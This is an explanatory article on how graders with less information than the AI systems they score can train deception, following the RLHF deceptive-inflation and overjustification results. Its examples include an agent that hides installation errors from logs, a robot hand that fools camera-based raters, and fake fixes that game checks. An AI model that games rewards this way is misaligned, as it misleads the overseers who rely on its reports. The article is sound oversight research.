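# Scoring AI Outputs with Graders Who Observe Less than the System Being Scored

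## What the grader sees and what the system sees

Developers train and test AI systems largely by scoring them. The system produces an answer, a computer program or a few seconds of robot movement, for example, and a grader scores it. In training, the system is then adjusted so that whatever scored well becomes more common. The grader may be a person, another model, a suite of software tests or a published metric. Scores can also change behaviour without training, through competition. A hospital whose income or ranking depends on a quality measure has reason to change what it does until the measure improves.

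The grader often has less information than the system it grades. A coding agent has processed every file it opened and every error message it triggered, while the person rating its work may have only a log and a one-paragraph summary. The score then measures how good the work looks to the grader, which may differ from how good it is.

### From a score to behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. The rule that picks the system's next action is called a *policy*, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Points can serve as the reward in a video game, but nobody has a good formula for rewarding a task like cleaning a table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead asks people to judge what the system did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano,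 Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the contractors' choices, and the policy was trained using its predictions as the reward.

The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers add up to $R_1$ for the first clip and $R_2$ for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

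$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

When two options have equal totals, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An option that leads by two points has about an 88 per cent chance. Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the contractors' actual choices most probable.

This saves a lot of human time, since the contractors judged less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took under an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The reward model graded nearly all of that experience, extending the person's judgement, including its mistakes, to behaviour that no person looked at.

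The first of two recurring examples comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024). An AI agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The agent types commands, a log file collects their output, and the human rater sees only the log. By adding a few characters to a command, the agent can send its error messages to a location that discards them. Suppose the CUDA installation fails in two runs, and the log shows the error in the first but nothing in the second. A rater who takes the absence of an error message as a sign of success prefers the second run, and training then favours hiding errors, a pattern that Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. They deliberately kept the example small, but in practice they expect the effect to occur within logs of thousands of lines.

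The other example is a surgeon who chooses which patients to operate on, while a regulator publishes the average result among those patients. It follows *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which models hospitals but applies the same analysis wherever the party being measured controls whom it treats, including in schools. A *treated case* is one on which the system chose to act, here a patient who had the operation. The trouble with surgical report cards is that healthy patients raise the surgeon's average whether or not surgery helps them.

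### Hidden facts and hard judgements

A grader can fail to score an output correctly for three reasons. It may not observe the relevant facts (*partial observability*). It may have the facts but be less able than the system to judge them (an *ability gap*). Or the correct score may depend on an outcome that never happened.

The software installer is a case of partial observability, and a much older one is a simulated robot that OpenAI described in a 2017 post. The robot's task was to grasp objects, but it instead placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to raters to be grasping it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth, and reported that this dealt with the problem. OpenAI published an animation and a short description without success rates, so the case is an anecdote, but the mechanism is clear enough. Grasping and hovering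 looked the same on the raters' screens, so they received the same reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that when the picture leaves out part of the world, no function of the picture can express how desirable the behaviour was. The policy found a high-scoring pose by trial and error, and nothing in the account requires it to have had any notion of a rater or any wish to fool one.

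Suppose instead that a model gives the grader a complete two-hundred-page proof, but the grader cannot tell whether a step on page 140 follows from the one before it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera feed and LiDAR data (distance measurements by laser) to a human operator. The operator receives exactly what the drone receives but cannot interpret the LiDAR data, which arrive as clouds of points, and the drone's estimates of the shapes around it may be much better than the operator's. Ordinary reading tasks can produce the same gap. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, cited in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

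The survey classes partial observability as a tractable problem and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental one, but calls the distinction soft. It is also soft in practice, since a rater paid a fixed sum per example will not read all of a complete forty-thousand-line log, and the lines they skip might as well be missing. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because showing graders more helps only if they can use it. White lines helped raters judge the robot hand, but more LiDAR points would not help the drone's operator.

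### Outcomes that never happened

After a surgeon operates, we can see how the patient fares but not how the same patient would have fared without the operation. Statisticians therefore define two *potential outcomes* for every case: Y(1), the result if the case receives the treatment, and Y(0), the result if it does not. The effect of surgery on a patient is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Once the surgeon has decided whether to operate, only one of the two outcomes can be observed, and the other is called the *counterfactual outcome*. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a study therefore fills in only half of the table of potential outcomes. Trying both options in turn does not fill in the other half. Someone who skipped aspirin yesterday and took it today counts as two separate cases, because today's headache might have lifted anyway. Using this notation also requires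 assuming that treating one patient does not alter another's outcome and that "treatment" means one definite thing.

Neither the surgeon nor the regulator has observed Y(0) for a treated patient. The surgeon only has better information about what predicts it, such as the patient's frailty, which may never enter the regulator's database. No instrument can reveal a treated patient's Y(0), which makes it unlike most hidden facts. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, for example, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

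Better prediction alone can distort a score substantially. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients whose untreated outcomes, Y(0), follow a standard normal distribution, and sets each patient's treatment effect to Y(0) − 0.5. Treatment therefore harms the average patient by half a point but helps those who would have done well without it. A "clueless doctor" who assigns treatment by coin flip gets a difference between treated and untreated patients of −0.55, close to the true average effect. A "perfect doctor" who knows every individual effect and treats only patients whom treatment won't hurt gets a difference of +2.17.

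The expected difference is about 2.29 points. Of this, 1.65 arises because the chosen patients were healthier to begin with, so even a useless treatment given to them would have scored 1.65. The remaining 0.64 is the benefit of the treatment. The comparison therefore overstates the benefit to these patients more than threefold, even though the perfect doctor is doing right by every patient.

### Scalable oversight

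*Scalable oversight* usually refers to both the problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided and the methods meant to solve it. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where the difficulty was mainly that thorough evaluations took too many resources to run often. In the paper's example, a robot must learn to clean an office from a few thorough evaluations and a proxy that is easier to measure but misses side effects and tricks a thorough evaluation would catch.

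Later definitions emphasize ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents the 2016 definition alongside a 2022 definition from Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses how to supply accurate training supervision for tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the most abstract version, in which a function *f* that encodes people's true preferences is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. It also objects that the existing literature assumes the AI can already compute *f* and neglects how a model would learn it.

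This last formulation fits the surgeon's case badly. Nobody can compute a treated patient's Y(0), so the system can have only a better estimate of it, not the correct answer. This is one reason Wang and colleagues turn to contract theory and causal inference for remedies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* credits the oversight methods with progress in limited scenarios but finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

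### What optimisation does to a grader's mistakes

Every grader makes mistakes. How much they matter depends heavily on whether the system can learn to bring them about.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe it, an automatic verifier replaces the human labeller, often marking each answer 1 or 0. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the advantage of being right shrinks from 1 to

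$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With error rates of 20 and 10 per cent, J is 0.7. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier noise, gives this factor for errors that depend only on whether the answer is right. If J is above zero, training still pushes towards right answers, though more weakly, and the noise averages out over many samples. Cai and colleagues also found that correcting for the two error rates improved training under both synthetic and real verifier noise.

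Christiano and colleagues had made a similar allowance for human raters by assuming, in their reward model, a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. This accounts for a rater's occasional mistakes, but not for a group of raters who all misjudge depth from the same camera angle.

*Checking the Checkers* calls an error *systematic* when a feature of the answer triggers it, such as a particular keyword or layout. Training can teach a policy to produce that trigger, whereas a random error has no trigger to learn. A wrongly accepted answer becomes *exploitable* when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Suppose that the software installer's rater approves a failed installation only when the log is empty, and that before training the agent happens to suppress its errors in one of every fifty failed runs. An audit at that stage would find the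 rater wrong about 2 per cent of failures. Those runs earn full marks, so training makes them more frequent. Once the agent suppresses errors every time, the rater is wrong about every failure, even though its standard hasn't changed.

Experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck, 2026) support this. The paper reports training models on arithmetic tasks with verifiers that erred in controlled ways. Consistently rejecting certain right answers had much the same effect as random noise, but consistently accepting certain wrong ones led to outcomes ranging from a plateau below the achievable level to a collapse in performance. A verifier's error rate on individual samples was not enough to judge its quality. Arithmetic is a narrow test, so the effects may not be as severe on other tasks.

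Overlooked merit can sometimes do harm, however. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a hypothetical example with two kinds of action. A is worth 1, and raters always recognise this. B is worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. A therefore wins 60 per cent of comparisons between the two, and a system trained on those comparisons learns to do A.

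## Why a partial view rewards looking good over doing well

A grader who overlooks a failure or a success can teach a system the wrong thing. Lang and colleagues model both mistakes using the standard theory of RLHF, except that the system sees everything that happens during a run and the grader sees only part of it. That change is enough for training to select a policy that looks better to the grader than the best policy but performs worse.

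### True return and observed return

A run, written $s$, is a sequence of states. In the software installation, the states include a computer with the graphics drivers in place and a computer with a broken copy of CUDA. Each state has a reward, which represents how much the grader would value that state if they knew about it. The *true return* of a run, $G(s)$, is the sum of its rewards. A policy can produce many runs, and its true value $J$ is the average of $G$ over them.

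The grader sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and several different runs may leave the same log. The grader therefore has to guess. Write $B(s' \mid o)$ for the probability they give to run $s'$ after seeing observation $o$. The probabilities must add up to one, but they need not be accurate or even sensible. The grader then values a log at the average true return of the runs that might lie behind it, which is the *observed return*:

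$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

The grader in this model cares about the state of the computer, not about how tidy the logs are. $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the grader's estimate of that state.

Next, the grader compares pairs of runs. The chance of preferring one over the other follows the reward model's formula, with observed returns in place of $R_1$ and $R_2$. The learning algorithm doesn't account for logs or beliefs, and treats each comparison as if the grader had seen both runs in full. Given enough comparisons, it can estimate these chances and use them to calculate the difference in return between two runs. This is a difference in observed return, but the algorithm treats it as a difference in true return. By comparing every run with one fixed run, it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ for all of them, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Reinforcement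 learning then searches for the policy with the highest average observed return, $J_{\text{obs}}$.

More data does not help, since even unlimited comparisons only let the algorithm learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ more exactly. The derivation requires each run to produce one definite observation, because if observations are random, returns can no longer be recovered from choice frequencies in the same way. It also assumes that the algorithm can score a run as a whole. A reward model that adds up scores for separate moments may not be able to represent $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

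### Why at least one of two failures must occur

The grader can misjudge a run in either direction. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which observed return exceeds true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. At most one of them is positive for any run, so $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$. Averaging over the runs that a policy $\pi$ produces gives

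$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference, the truly best policy $\pi^*$. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than $\pi^*$ and also a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than $\pi^*$ and also a lower $J$. The second name comes from psychology, where the overjustification effect occurs when people lose their own motivation for a task once someone rewards them for it. The paper's illustration is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest to discuss what to do next, but instead spends the full hour on last week's work. The adviser learns more about the work, but the student gets less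 out of the meeting.

Their central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and policy $\pi^*$ maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof takes a few lines. Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$, the difference $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$ is positive. Since it is worse, $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})$ is positive too. Their sum is the amount by which the gap between appearance and value grows when we move from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. Replacing each policy's gap with its two errors gives

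$$\big[\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] > 0$$

At least one bracket must be positive. If overestimation has increased, this is deceptive inflation, because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ also looks better. If underestimation has decreased, this is overjustification, because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is also worse.

The theorem is close to bookkeeping. It shows that a worse policy can look better than the best one only through these two errors. It doesn't estimate how large either error will be, and it covers only policies that are optimal for the score, which real training may never reach. Nothing need go wrong if the best policy also looks best.

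The proof hardly depends on RLHF. In episode 33 of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2024) asked Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, whether the trade-off was specific to RLHF. Emmons thought it would arise in any process that maximises what a person believes about the results, though he wanted to check the mathematics. The lemma behind the theorem does apply to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, however someone chooses between them. A manager who picks contractors by reading their progress reports faces the same two failures without training anything.

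### The installation in numbers

The installation example shows how much suspicion it takes to prevent deceptive inflation. The numbers are illustrative and simpler than the paper's. The agent has installed the drivers and must decide what to do about CUDA, which installs successfully half the time. A working installation is worth 4, and skipping CUDA is worth 0. A failure that appears in the log is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because the user will run into it later without knowing the cause.

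Installing openly is worth $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 1$ on average. Hiding the errors is worth $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times (-3) = 0.5$. The agent should therefore install CUDA openly.

A successful installation prints a confirmation whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so the grader scores successes correctly. The difficulty is a log with nothing in it about CUDA, which could mean that the agent skipped the step or that it failed and hid the error. If the grader thinks a hidden failure has probability $p$, they value the empty log at $-3p$. Hiding errors then appears to be worth

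$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times (-3p) = 2 - 1.5p$$

The grader has nothing to guess about an open installation, so it receives its true value of 1. Hiding scores higher whenever $p$, the grader's probability that an empty log conceals a failure, is below 2/3. For example, a grader who is 60 per cent sure of a concealed failure still gives hiding 1.1 points, compared with 1 for honesty.

When $p = 1/3$, a hidden failure appears to be worth −1 but is really worth −3, an overestimate of 2 points. This happens in half the runs, so the average overestimation error is 1, the gap between how good hiding errors looks (1.5) and how good it is (0.5). Open installation has no overestimation error, so hiding errors meets both conditions for deceptive inflation.

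The threshold is the harm of a visible failure divided by the harm of a hidden one. It does not depend on how often the installation works, because the two ways of installing differ only when it fails. In the paper, these harms are $5$ and $5 + r$, where $r$ is the extra harm from hiding, so the threshold is $5/(5+r)$. Lang and colleagues also ran the learning procedure for many values of $r$ and of the grader's suspicion, and the agent switched from hiding to installing openly exactly at this threshold. They used a simulated grader and gave the algorithm the grader's exact choice probabilities, so the experiment checks their algebra but provides no evidence about how people behave.

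Making graders more suspicious works here, but it can fail if the installation is a bad idea to begin with, for example if it succeeds only one time in five.

| Chance that the installation works | Action | True value | Apparent value, $p = 1/3$ | Apparent value, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Skip CUDA | 0 | −1 | −2.7 |
| 50% | Install openly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
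| 20% | Skip CUDA | 0 | −1 | −2.7 |
| 20% | Install openly | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 20% | Install and hide errors | −1.6 | 0 | −1.36 |

At a 20 per cent chance of success, the agent should not try to install CUDA. With a trusting grader ($p = 1/3$), it learns to try the installation and hide the likely failure. With a suspicious grader ($p = 0.9$), it learns to install openly, at an average loss of 0.8, because the grader suspects an agent that skips the installation of hiding a failure. This second result is overjustification. The grader scores the open installation correctly, whereas it would have underestimated skipping by 2.7 points, but the user is worse off.

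No value of $p$ produces the right behaviour in this case. Hiding always looks better than skipping, because it leaves the same empty log as skipping if the installation fails and a visible success if it works. The paper's numbers give the same result whenever the chance of success is above zero but too low to justify the attempt.

### Paying for proof

In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the grader cannot see the agent's good work. The agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a numerical computing library. By default, the NumPy installer prints errors but nothing on success. A "verbose" setting makes it print a long log, which proves that the installation worked but is a nuisance to read.

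An empty log now means either that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. Under the paper's formulas, if skipping NumPy is worth 0, a quiet success is worth 5 and a failure −1. If the verbose record lowers the value of a success by 1 point and the installation works half the time, then installing quietly is worth 2 on average and installing verbosely 1.5. If a grader who sees an empty log assigns probability $d$ to NumPy being installed, skipping appears to be worth $5d$ and quiet installation $2.5d - 0.5$, which is always lower. Verbose installation appears to be worth 1.5.

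The agent therefore never learns the best policy. If $d$ is below 0.3, it learns to install verbosely, giving up half a point to show the grader what it did. If $d$ is above 0.3, it learns to do nothing and get the credit the grader gives for empty logs. In a simulation like the earlier one, the trained agent followed this prediction in all but four of the combinations tested.

The terminology fits awkwardly when the agent does nothing. At $d = 0.9$, skipping looks like 4.5 and is worth 0, which is plainly deceptive inflation. The paper's results also list it as overjustification. This is correct by the definition, because the grader underestimated quiet successes by a quarter of a point on average, and an agent that never installs anything produces no successes to underestimate. But such an agent hasn't justified anything. The definition requires only that an error fell and value was lost,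 not that the agent gave up that value in order to inform the grader.

Overjustification is usually the milder failure, since the grader ends up with a more accurate picture. Filan suggested to Emmons that it is a side effect of guarding against deception. A grader who thinks the agent may be hiding something will demand proof, which takes time. Emmons agreed that it could be seen as a drawback of caution and did not regard it as a new danger. They also compared it with costly signalling in economics, where people prove a quality by doing something expensive. Emmons pointed out that the signaller bears that expense, whereas an agent that overjustifies gets a higher score while the person it works for loses out.

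A mild effect can still be large, however. In the CUDA example at 20 per cent, getting proof meant accepting an installation that would probably fail.

### Hard cases for the definitions

Agents can also hide things they did not cause. In one of Lang and colleagues' abstract examples, a run begins by chance in one of several states, two of which look the same to the grader. Suppose the bad one is worth −10 points and the good one 1. From the bad state, the agent can go directly to a neutral state, which the grader recognises, or pass through the good state first and gain 1 point. The detour is better, but it takes an extra step, and the delay reveals that the run began badly. If the grader thinks the two starting states are equally likely when there is no delay, the direct route appears to be worth −4.5 and the detour −9, so the agent learns to give up a point to hide its bad luck. If the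 signs are reversed, so that the starting state is worth 10 and the detour loses 1 point, the agent learns to take the detour to reveal its good luck. A hospital that receives unusually sick patients has a similar reason to obscure how sick they were on arrival.

A policy can look better than it is without being at fault. Suppose four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 2 and 0, and the grader cannot tell 10 from 6 or 2 from 0, so it scores the first pair as 8 and the second as 1. The agent can get the 6 for certain, or take a gamble that yields 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The certain 6 is the better choice, and training will teach the agent to take it, because it looks like 8 while the gamble looks like 4.5 on average. The grader overestimates this policy by 2 points, but the definition does not count that as inflation, because it compares a policy with the best one available and here the two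 are the same. Lang and colleagues also construct the opposite case, where the trained policy is better than it looks but still not the best, because the best action resembles a disastrous one.

Whether an agent counts as deceptive depends on the reference policy it is compared with. In the interview, Emmons gave the example of an agent that stands still instead of reading page 79 of a telephone directory aloud. You don't learn the names on that page, but it would be odd to accuse the agent of deceiving you. The definition avoids that accusation in two ways. It counts only errors about return, so it ignores names you don't care about, and it compares the agent with a policy that does the task well, not with the most informative policy possible. Filan raised a case that the definition handles less well. If the best policy happens to explain a great deal along the way, an ordinary agent may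 count as deceptive just because it explains less. Emmons said the team had considered letting users of the definition supply their own reference policy but decided against it because a different reference could change the meaning too much.

Lang and colleagues adapt their definition of "deceptive" from Park and colleagues, who define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The definition doesn't require the agent to know what the grader believes, and Emmons told Filan that this was deliberate. An agent can learn to deceive by trial and error, as the simulated robot hand did. Suppose a robot opens the refrigerator and its owner somehow concludes that the whole house is clean. If this happens once, it is just the owner's mistake, but if training then makes the robot open the refrigerator more and more often because of the marks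 it gets, the mistake has become the reason for the behaviour.

Other researchers, including Ward and colleagues, define deception as intentional. The choice of definition doesn't change the mathematics, but it does change what evidence is needed to call a system deceptive. Finding deceptive inflation in a trained system shows that the score rewarded a false impression, but not that the system planned to create one.

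Hiding information is even weaker evidence of misaligned goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that fully shares a person's goals but does not know exactly what they are. An action is *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but left the person better informed. Even this assistant must sometimes interfere. For example, if it knows that one of two search results is a scam and cannot send a message, it might remove the scam so that the remaining results convey what it knows. It might also withhold information to learn the person's preferences from what they choose without it. The incentive to test preferences disappears if the person can state them.

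### Would a better model of the grader change the result?

The formula for the grader's choices assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, a common model in which people sometimes pick the option that looks worse, but less often when the difference is large. Real people do not follow it precisely. Lang and colleagues reply that the assumption is optimistic. If people always chose the option that looked better, their choices would show only which option that was. Under Boltzmann rationality, the error rate also shows how much better it looked, so the algorithm learns more from the comparisons than it likely would in practice. Lang and colleagues argue that if training goes wrong even with this help, less regular graders are unlikely to fix the problem.

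That is a reasonable expectation but not a proof, since one mistake can in principle cancel another. They give an example in which no way of choosing would help. In programming terms, suppose an agent can give up visibly, write a fake fix that always appears to work, or write a real fix that is by far the best option but occasionally fails visibly. The grader sees only "works" or "failed". If the grader's choices favour "works", the agent learns to write the fake, which never fails visibly. If they favour "failed", it learns to give up. Neither rule leads the agent to prefer the real fix. The example shows that in some situations every choice rule fails, but not that this is true of most situations.

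Assuming Boltzmann errors favors the learning algorithm in Lang and colleagues' model, but these errors can cause problems in other settings. Emmons and colleagues show that if a person makes more mistakes when they have complete information, an assistant may do better by suppressing some of it to make the decision easier.

Other simplifications seem more serious. People reading a log don't work out probabilities for every possible history of the computer. At best, they form beliefs about a few features that matter, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. The model also leaves out anything the agent tells the grader about its own work. An agent that manages someone's savings could simply report that they are growing. Such reports would give the agent another way to shape the grader's beliefs, so the model probably understates the problem by leaving them out.

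Another objection is that a sufficiently well-informed grader would not be fooled. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}} = J$ if the grader knows exactly which policy produced the run, understands the environment and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the example where the installation works half the time, a grader who knows that the agent always hides its errors will read every empty log as a failure, so $p = 1$ and hiding appears to be worth 0.5, its true value. A grader who knows that the agent always skips CUDA will value the same empty log at 0. Such a grader could score the policy correctly without seeing any logs, by working out its average return. The paper treats these conditions as unrealistic and does not use the result elsewhere.

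Emmons and colleagues extend the point to an agent that changes over time. A person who knows the starting policy and the rule for updating it can stay *calibrated*, meaning that things they consider 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. Interference makes this person less certain but not systematically wrong, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception".

Even a calibrated grader can reward hiding errors if it doesn't know the agent's policy. If half the empty logs in the training comparisons come from skipped installations and half from hidden failures, a grader with $p = 0.5$ is right about them as a group. But hiding errors still appears to be worth 1.25, compared with 1 for open installation, so training favours hiding. Once the agent hides every failure and never skips an installation, every empty log conceals a failure, but the reward model still reflects the grader's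 estimate that only half do.

Fresh comparisons could correct this, but then the agent would change again. Filan described this as an equilibrium problem. A grader who strongly expects deception gets an agent that constantly proves it isn't deceiving, while a grader who expects almost none gets an agent that deceives. The grader has to find a belief that remains true of the agent it produces. Emmons said the team had thought of this as choosing $B$ strategically, with the grader reading observations in whichever way leads to the best behaviour, even if it isn't the most accurate.

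When the installation works half the time, the grader can simply treat every empty log as a hidden failure, and the agent will learn to install openly and produce no empty logs. When it works one time in five, the same rule penalises the agent for correctly skipping the CUDA installation, and no other value of $p$ would do better. The grader would need a log that distinguishes a skipped installation from a hidden failure.

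## What can be recovered when the grader's view is known

In the installation example, training went wrong partly because the learning algorithm treated a judgement about a log as a judgement about the whole run. A designer who knew what the grader saw and how the grader interpreted it could credit each judgement to the runs the grader had in mind. Lang and colleagues ask how much this would achieve if the designer knew the grader's beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. Sometimes it recovers the true return completely, but in other cases no algorithm can, because very different returns would have produced the same feedback.

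### Returns that no comparison can tell apart

Suppose two runs leave the same log and the grader thinks they are equally likely. If the first run is worth 4 and the second 0, the grader values the log at 2. If the values are swapped, the grader still values the log at 2 and makes the same choices with the same probabilities. A designer who knows about the fifty-fifty belief therefore learns only that the two values average 2, which is also true of 100 and −96. But the agent can tell the runs apart, so if the algorithm infers (4, 0) when the true values are (0, 4), the agent will learn to produce the worthless run.

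Lang and colleagues call a return function *feedback-compatible* if a grader who used it would make exactly the same choices as the real grader. Every such function comes from changing the returns of some runs in a way that meets two conditions. For each log, the changes to the runs that could have produced it must average to zero under the grader's beliefs, so that the grader's choices stay the same. The new returns must also be sums of rewards for states, as the model requires. The changes that meet both conditions make up the *ambiguity*.

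In symbols, the grader's beliefs form a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ with a row for each log and a column for each run, so that $\mathbf{B} \cdot G$ lists the values the grader gives to the logs. The changes that $\mathbf{B}$ turns into zero are its kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$. A second matrix, $\Gamma$, turns rewards for states into returns for runs, and the returns it can produce are its image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$. Theorem 5.2 states that a return function $\tilde{G}$ is feedback-compatible exactly when

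$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

for some constant $c$. In the two-run example, $G' = (-4, 4)$ turns (4, 0) into (0, 4). The proof is short. As in standard RLHF, the choice probabilities fix the value of every log up to a constant, and two return functions give the same values exactly when $\mathbf{B}$ turns their difference into zero. Unlike the theorem on deceptive inflation, this one also holds when the same run can produce different logs.

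### How structure in the reward helps

The requirement that returns come from state rewards can be enough to remove the ambiguity. In the NumPy example, a quiet success leaves the same log as installing Python and skipping NumPy. Suppose the grader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that such a log conceals a success, and values it at 5.5 points. That figure alone doesn't separate the two runs, but the grader can identify three others with certainty. With illustrative numbers, these are:

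- doing nothing, worth 0
- trying to install NumPy without Python, which visibly fails, worth −1
- installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy, worth 0

Comparing the first two runs shows that a visible failure is worth one point less than stopping. Replacing the failure in the third run with a stop must therefore add a point, so installing Python and skipping NumPy is worth 1. If a quiet success is worth $x$, then $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9x = 5.5$, which gives $x = 6$. The algorithm thus infers that a quiet success is worth 5 points more than skipping NumPy, although the grader never knowingly saw either. This assumes that a failure loses the same number of points wherever it occurs, so the answer will be wrong if the grader minds failures more once Python is installed.

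This reasoning does not apply to the CUDA example. A successful installation prints the same confirmation whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The model treats these as two different states, and the grader cannot identify with certainty any run that contains either one. In the earlier numbers, a working installation was worth 4, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −3. Suppose the grader thinks the two kinds of success are equally likely when they see a confirmation. Their feedback then also fits a return function that gives 8 to a success with errors suppressed and 0 to a success without suppression. Under that function, if the installation works half the time, suppressing errors appears to be worth $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times (-3) = 2.5$, and leaving them visible −1. The agent can therefore learn to hide errors even if the designer has modelled the grader's beliefs perfectly.

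The grader correctly values both kinds of success at 4, but the algorithm cannot determine that the grader values them equally. A designer willing to assume equal values could remove that part of the ambiguity.

### Testing the correction

Lang and colleagues tried this approach, *partial-observability-aware* RLHF, on four versions of the two examples. It changes one step of standard RLHF. To predict which of two runs the grader will prefer, it uses the average return under the grader's beliefs instead of each run's own return. They again simulated the grader, and they gave the algorithm the grader's exact choice probabilities and actual beliefs.

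| Example | Chance of success | Grader's belief when the log has no message | Standard RLHF | Aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Install openly | Skip CUDA | Skip CUDA |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
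| NumPy | 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The aware version found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. The theory predicts both NumPy successes, because that example has no ambiguity. The aware version failed in the first CUDA case, where the ambiguity remained and the learned rewards still favoured hiding errors. The second CUDA case is also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. All ten training runs in that case produced the same policy, so the luck probably lay in which compatible return function the fitting procedure tended to reach, rather than in any single run. The experiment shows that the correction can work, but a designer could have counted on only the two NumPy successes.

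With the correction, the agent no longer gains by changing its behaviour to correct the grader's impression, but the grader is as badly informed as before. It still underestimates the agent by 2.25 points on average in the last NumPy case, and by 5.4 in the second CUDA case.

Modelling the grader can also make the resulting policy worse. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which some return functions compatible with the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. They suggest looking for algorithms that favour safe return functions among the compatible ones, or that act cautiously when the correct one is uncertain.

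### Errors in the model of the grader

A real designer would have to estimate $\mathbf{B}$. Theorem 5.4 deals with small errors in that estimate, provided there is no ambiguity. Suppose the designer's matrix differs from the true one by at most $\rho$, and the algorithm chooses the return function $\tilde{G}$ whose predicted values for the logs come closest to the grader's. If $\rho$ is small enough, then

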